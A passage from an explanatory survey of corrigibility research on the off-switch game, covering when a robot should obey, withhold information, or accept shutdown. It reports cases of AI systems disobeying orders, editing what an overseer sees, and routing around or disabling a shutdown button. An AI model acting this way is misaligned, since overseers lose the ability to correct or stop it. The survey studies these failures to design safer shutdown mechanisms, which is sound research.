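If the person is perfectly rational, the robot does best by obeying every order. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, a learning robot obeys less over time, until it follows only the orders that are best. A noisier person is harder to learn from, so the robot's advantage over blind obedience grows more slowly, but it ends up larger.

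Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong model. A wrong noise scale makes no difference if the robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward, because it changes only the size of the estimate. The error can affect a robot that averages over its beliefs, because the prior fixes that size.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about does more harm than including an irrelevant one. If a cart's model doesn't include noise near the offices, the cart can explain stops there only as mistakes. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots too many features rather than too few, and should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

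In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were all it knew. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features nearly always would, so if the robot often wouldn't, it keeps obeying. In simulation, the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did not reduce it when none were.

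### A reason to withhold information

An agent that models the noise in an overseer's decisions may also find that it can reduce it. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that a person's Boltzmann rationality can give an assistant a reason to withhold information from them, even when the two share goals and neither has private information.

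Suppose one option is always better, sometimes by a little and sometimes by a lot. A Boltzmann-rational person who knows the exact difference will often choose wrongly when it is small. If the same person knows only which option is better, they will act on the average difference, which may be large enough to make mistakes rare in every case. The assistant can then get a better result on average by hiding the size of the difference. Emmons and colleagues show that for every level of noise there is some situation where this happens. With a perfectly rational person and no private information, the assistant never needs to withhold anything.

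In this theory, the assistant withholds information for the person's benefit. Emmons and colleagues haven't tested whether people choose better with less information, but an agent that controls an overseer's display and assumes a Boltzmann model could have a reason to edit what the overseer sees. If the model is wrong, the agent may remove details that the overseer would have used correctly.

### Should compliance depend on the estimated error?

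One position is that an agent should allow for the overseer's errors, because overseers do make them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. Milli and colleagues add that a car shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. An agent that ignores such errors will also learn the wrong things, as the cart does when it becomes certain of E after one press of the button.

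This last point supports modelling noise when learning, but it doesn't show that the agent should use the same model to decide whether to stop. The toddler example is a better argument for that, since stopping in the middle of a motorway may be dangerous. But the designers could instead keep the switch out of the child's reach, which would leave the car's response to adults unchanged.

The opposing position is that compliance shouldn't depend on the agent's own estimate of human error, because an agent that is confident in a wrong estimate will discount the corrections that could fix it. The cart example supports this. Under flat error, always waiting loses the cart only 0.05 units per manoeuvre if its beliefs are right, but gains it 0.52 if the true chance of E is 30 per cent instead of 10. The cart can't tell from its own beliefs which case it is in.

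Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the case with an example of a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, while a safe one is worth 1. The robot has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, it takes that action whatever the human orders. The human loses 2.5 on average from these cases, more than the most they can gain from the task. Better estimates of human error wouldn't help, because the robot already assumes that the human is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

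A shutdown command doesn't help either if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it. If the designers hard-code the response, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. He also finds that the burn-in test proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss a robot that can't distinguish shutting down from some other action, because the robot may predict every order correctly during the test and perform the wrong action afterwards.

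One reply is that hard-coding a response doesn't remove the agent's reasons to avoid the overseer. Carey shows that the faulty robot, knowing about the override, takes a route where the button doesn't work. If the designers give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong. If they give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, it leaves the button alone only when avoiding the button would reduce its reward. The cart that always stays put when stopped could have the same problem, and might learn to drive where the overseer can't see it.

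Another reply is that the original result was never meant to cover a badly wrong model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and they propose representing its uncertainty accurately. Carey answers that this would require uncertainty about everything that could matter, which is too much to compute. Calibrated uncertainty is useful for the errors that the designers anticipated, and a separate shutdown mechanism is useful for the rest.

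### When the overseer makes no errors

Even a perfectly rational overseer may not be enough if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the user's operating system, and only the user knows which version is installed.

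| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking, even though the user never makes a mistake.

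Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. But if the overseer doesn't, giving the overseer more information or the agent less can make the agent wait less often.

Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result also depends on the agent being able to ask without reducing its utility. In the cart table, a cart that is 99 per cent sure of A gains only 0.03 by waiting for a rational overseer, so it has no incentive to wait if the delay loses it more than that. Benavoli and colleagues find that when communication reduces utility, an agent with no uncertainty never waits, even for a rational overseer.

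*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent that learns human values will reliably shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unneeded shutdown, which in the warehouse would mean no spurious takeovers. The agent must also know what the human has observed.

### Compliance without an estimate of error

Some recent proposals avoid the question of how reliable the overseer is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate safety objectives that rank above its task, so that no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. The 0.05 units the cart expects to save by not waiting would no longer count. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to do what the human wants, and that building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It gives a way to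 modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown.

These designs can still use a noisy model of the overseer to learn from interventions. A cart could stop every time the overseer tells it to, infer a 66 per cent probability that its manoeuvre was bad, and ask the overseer about the manoeuvre once it has stopped.
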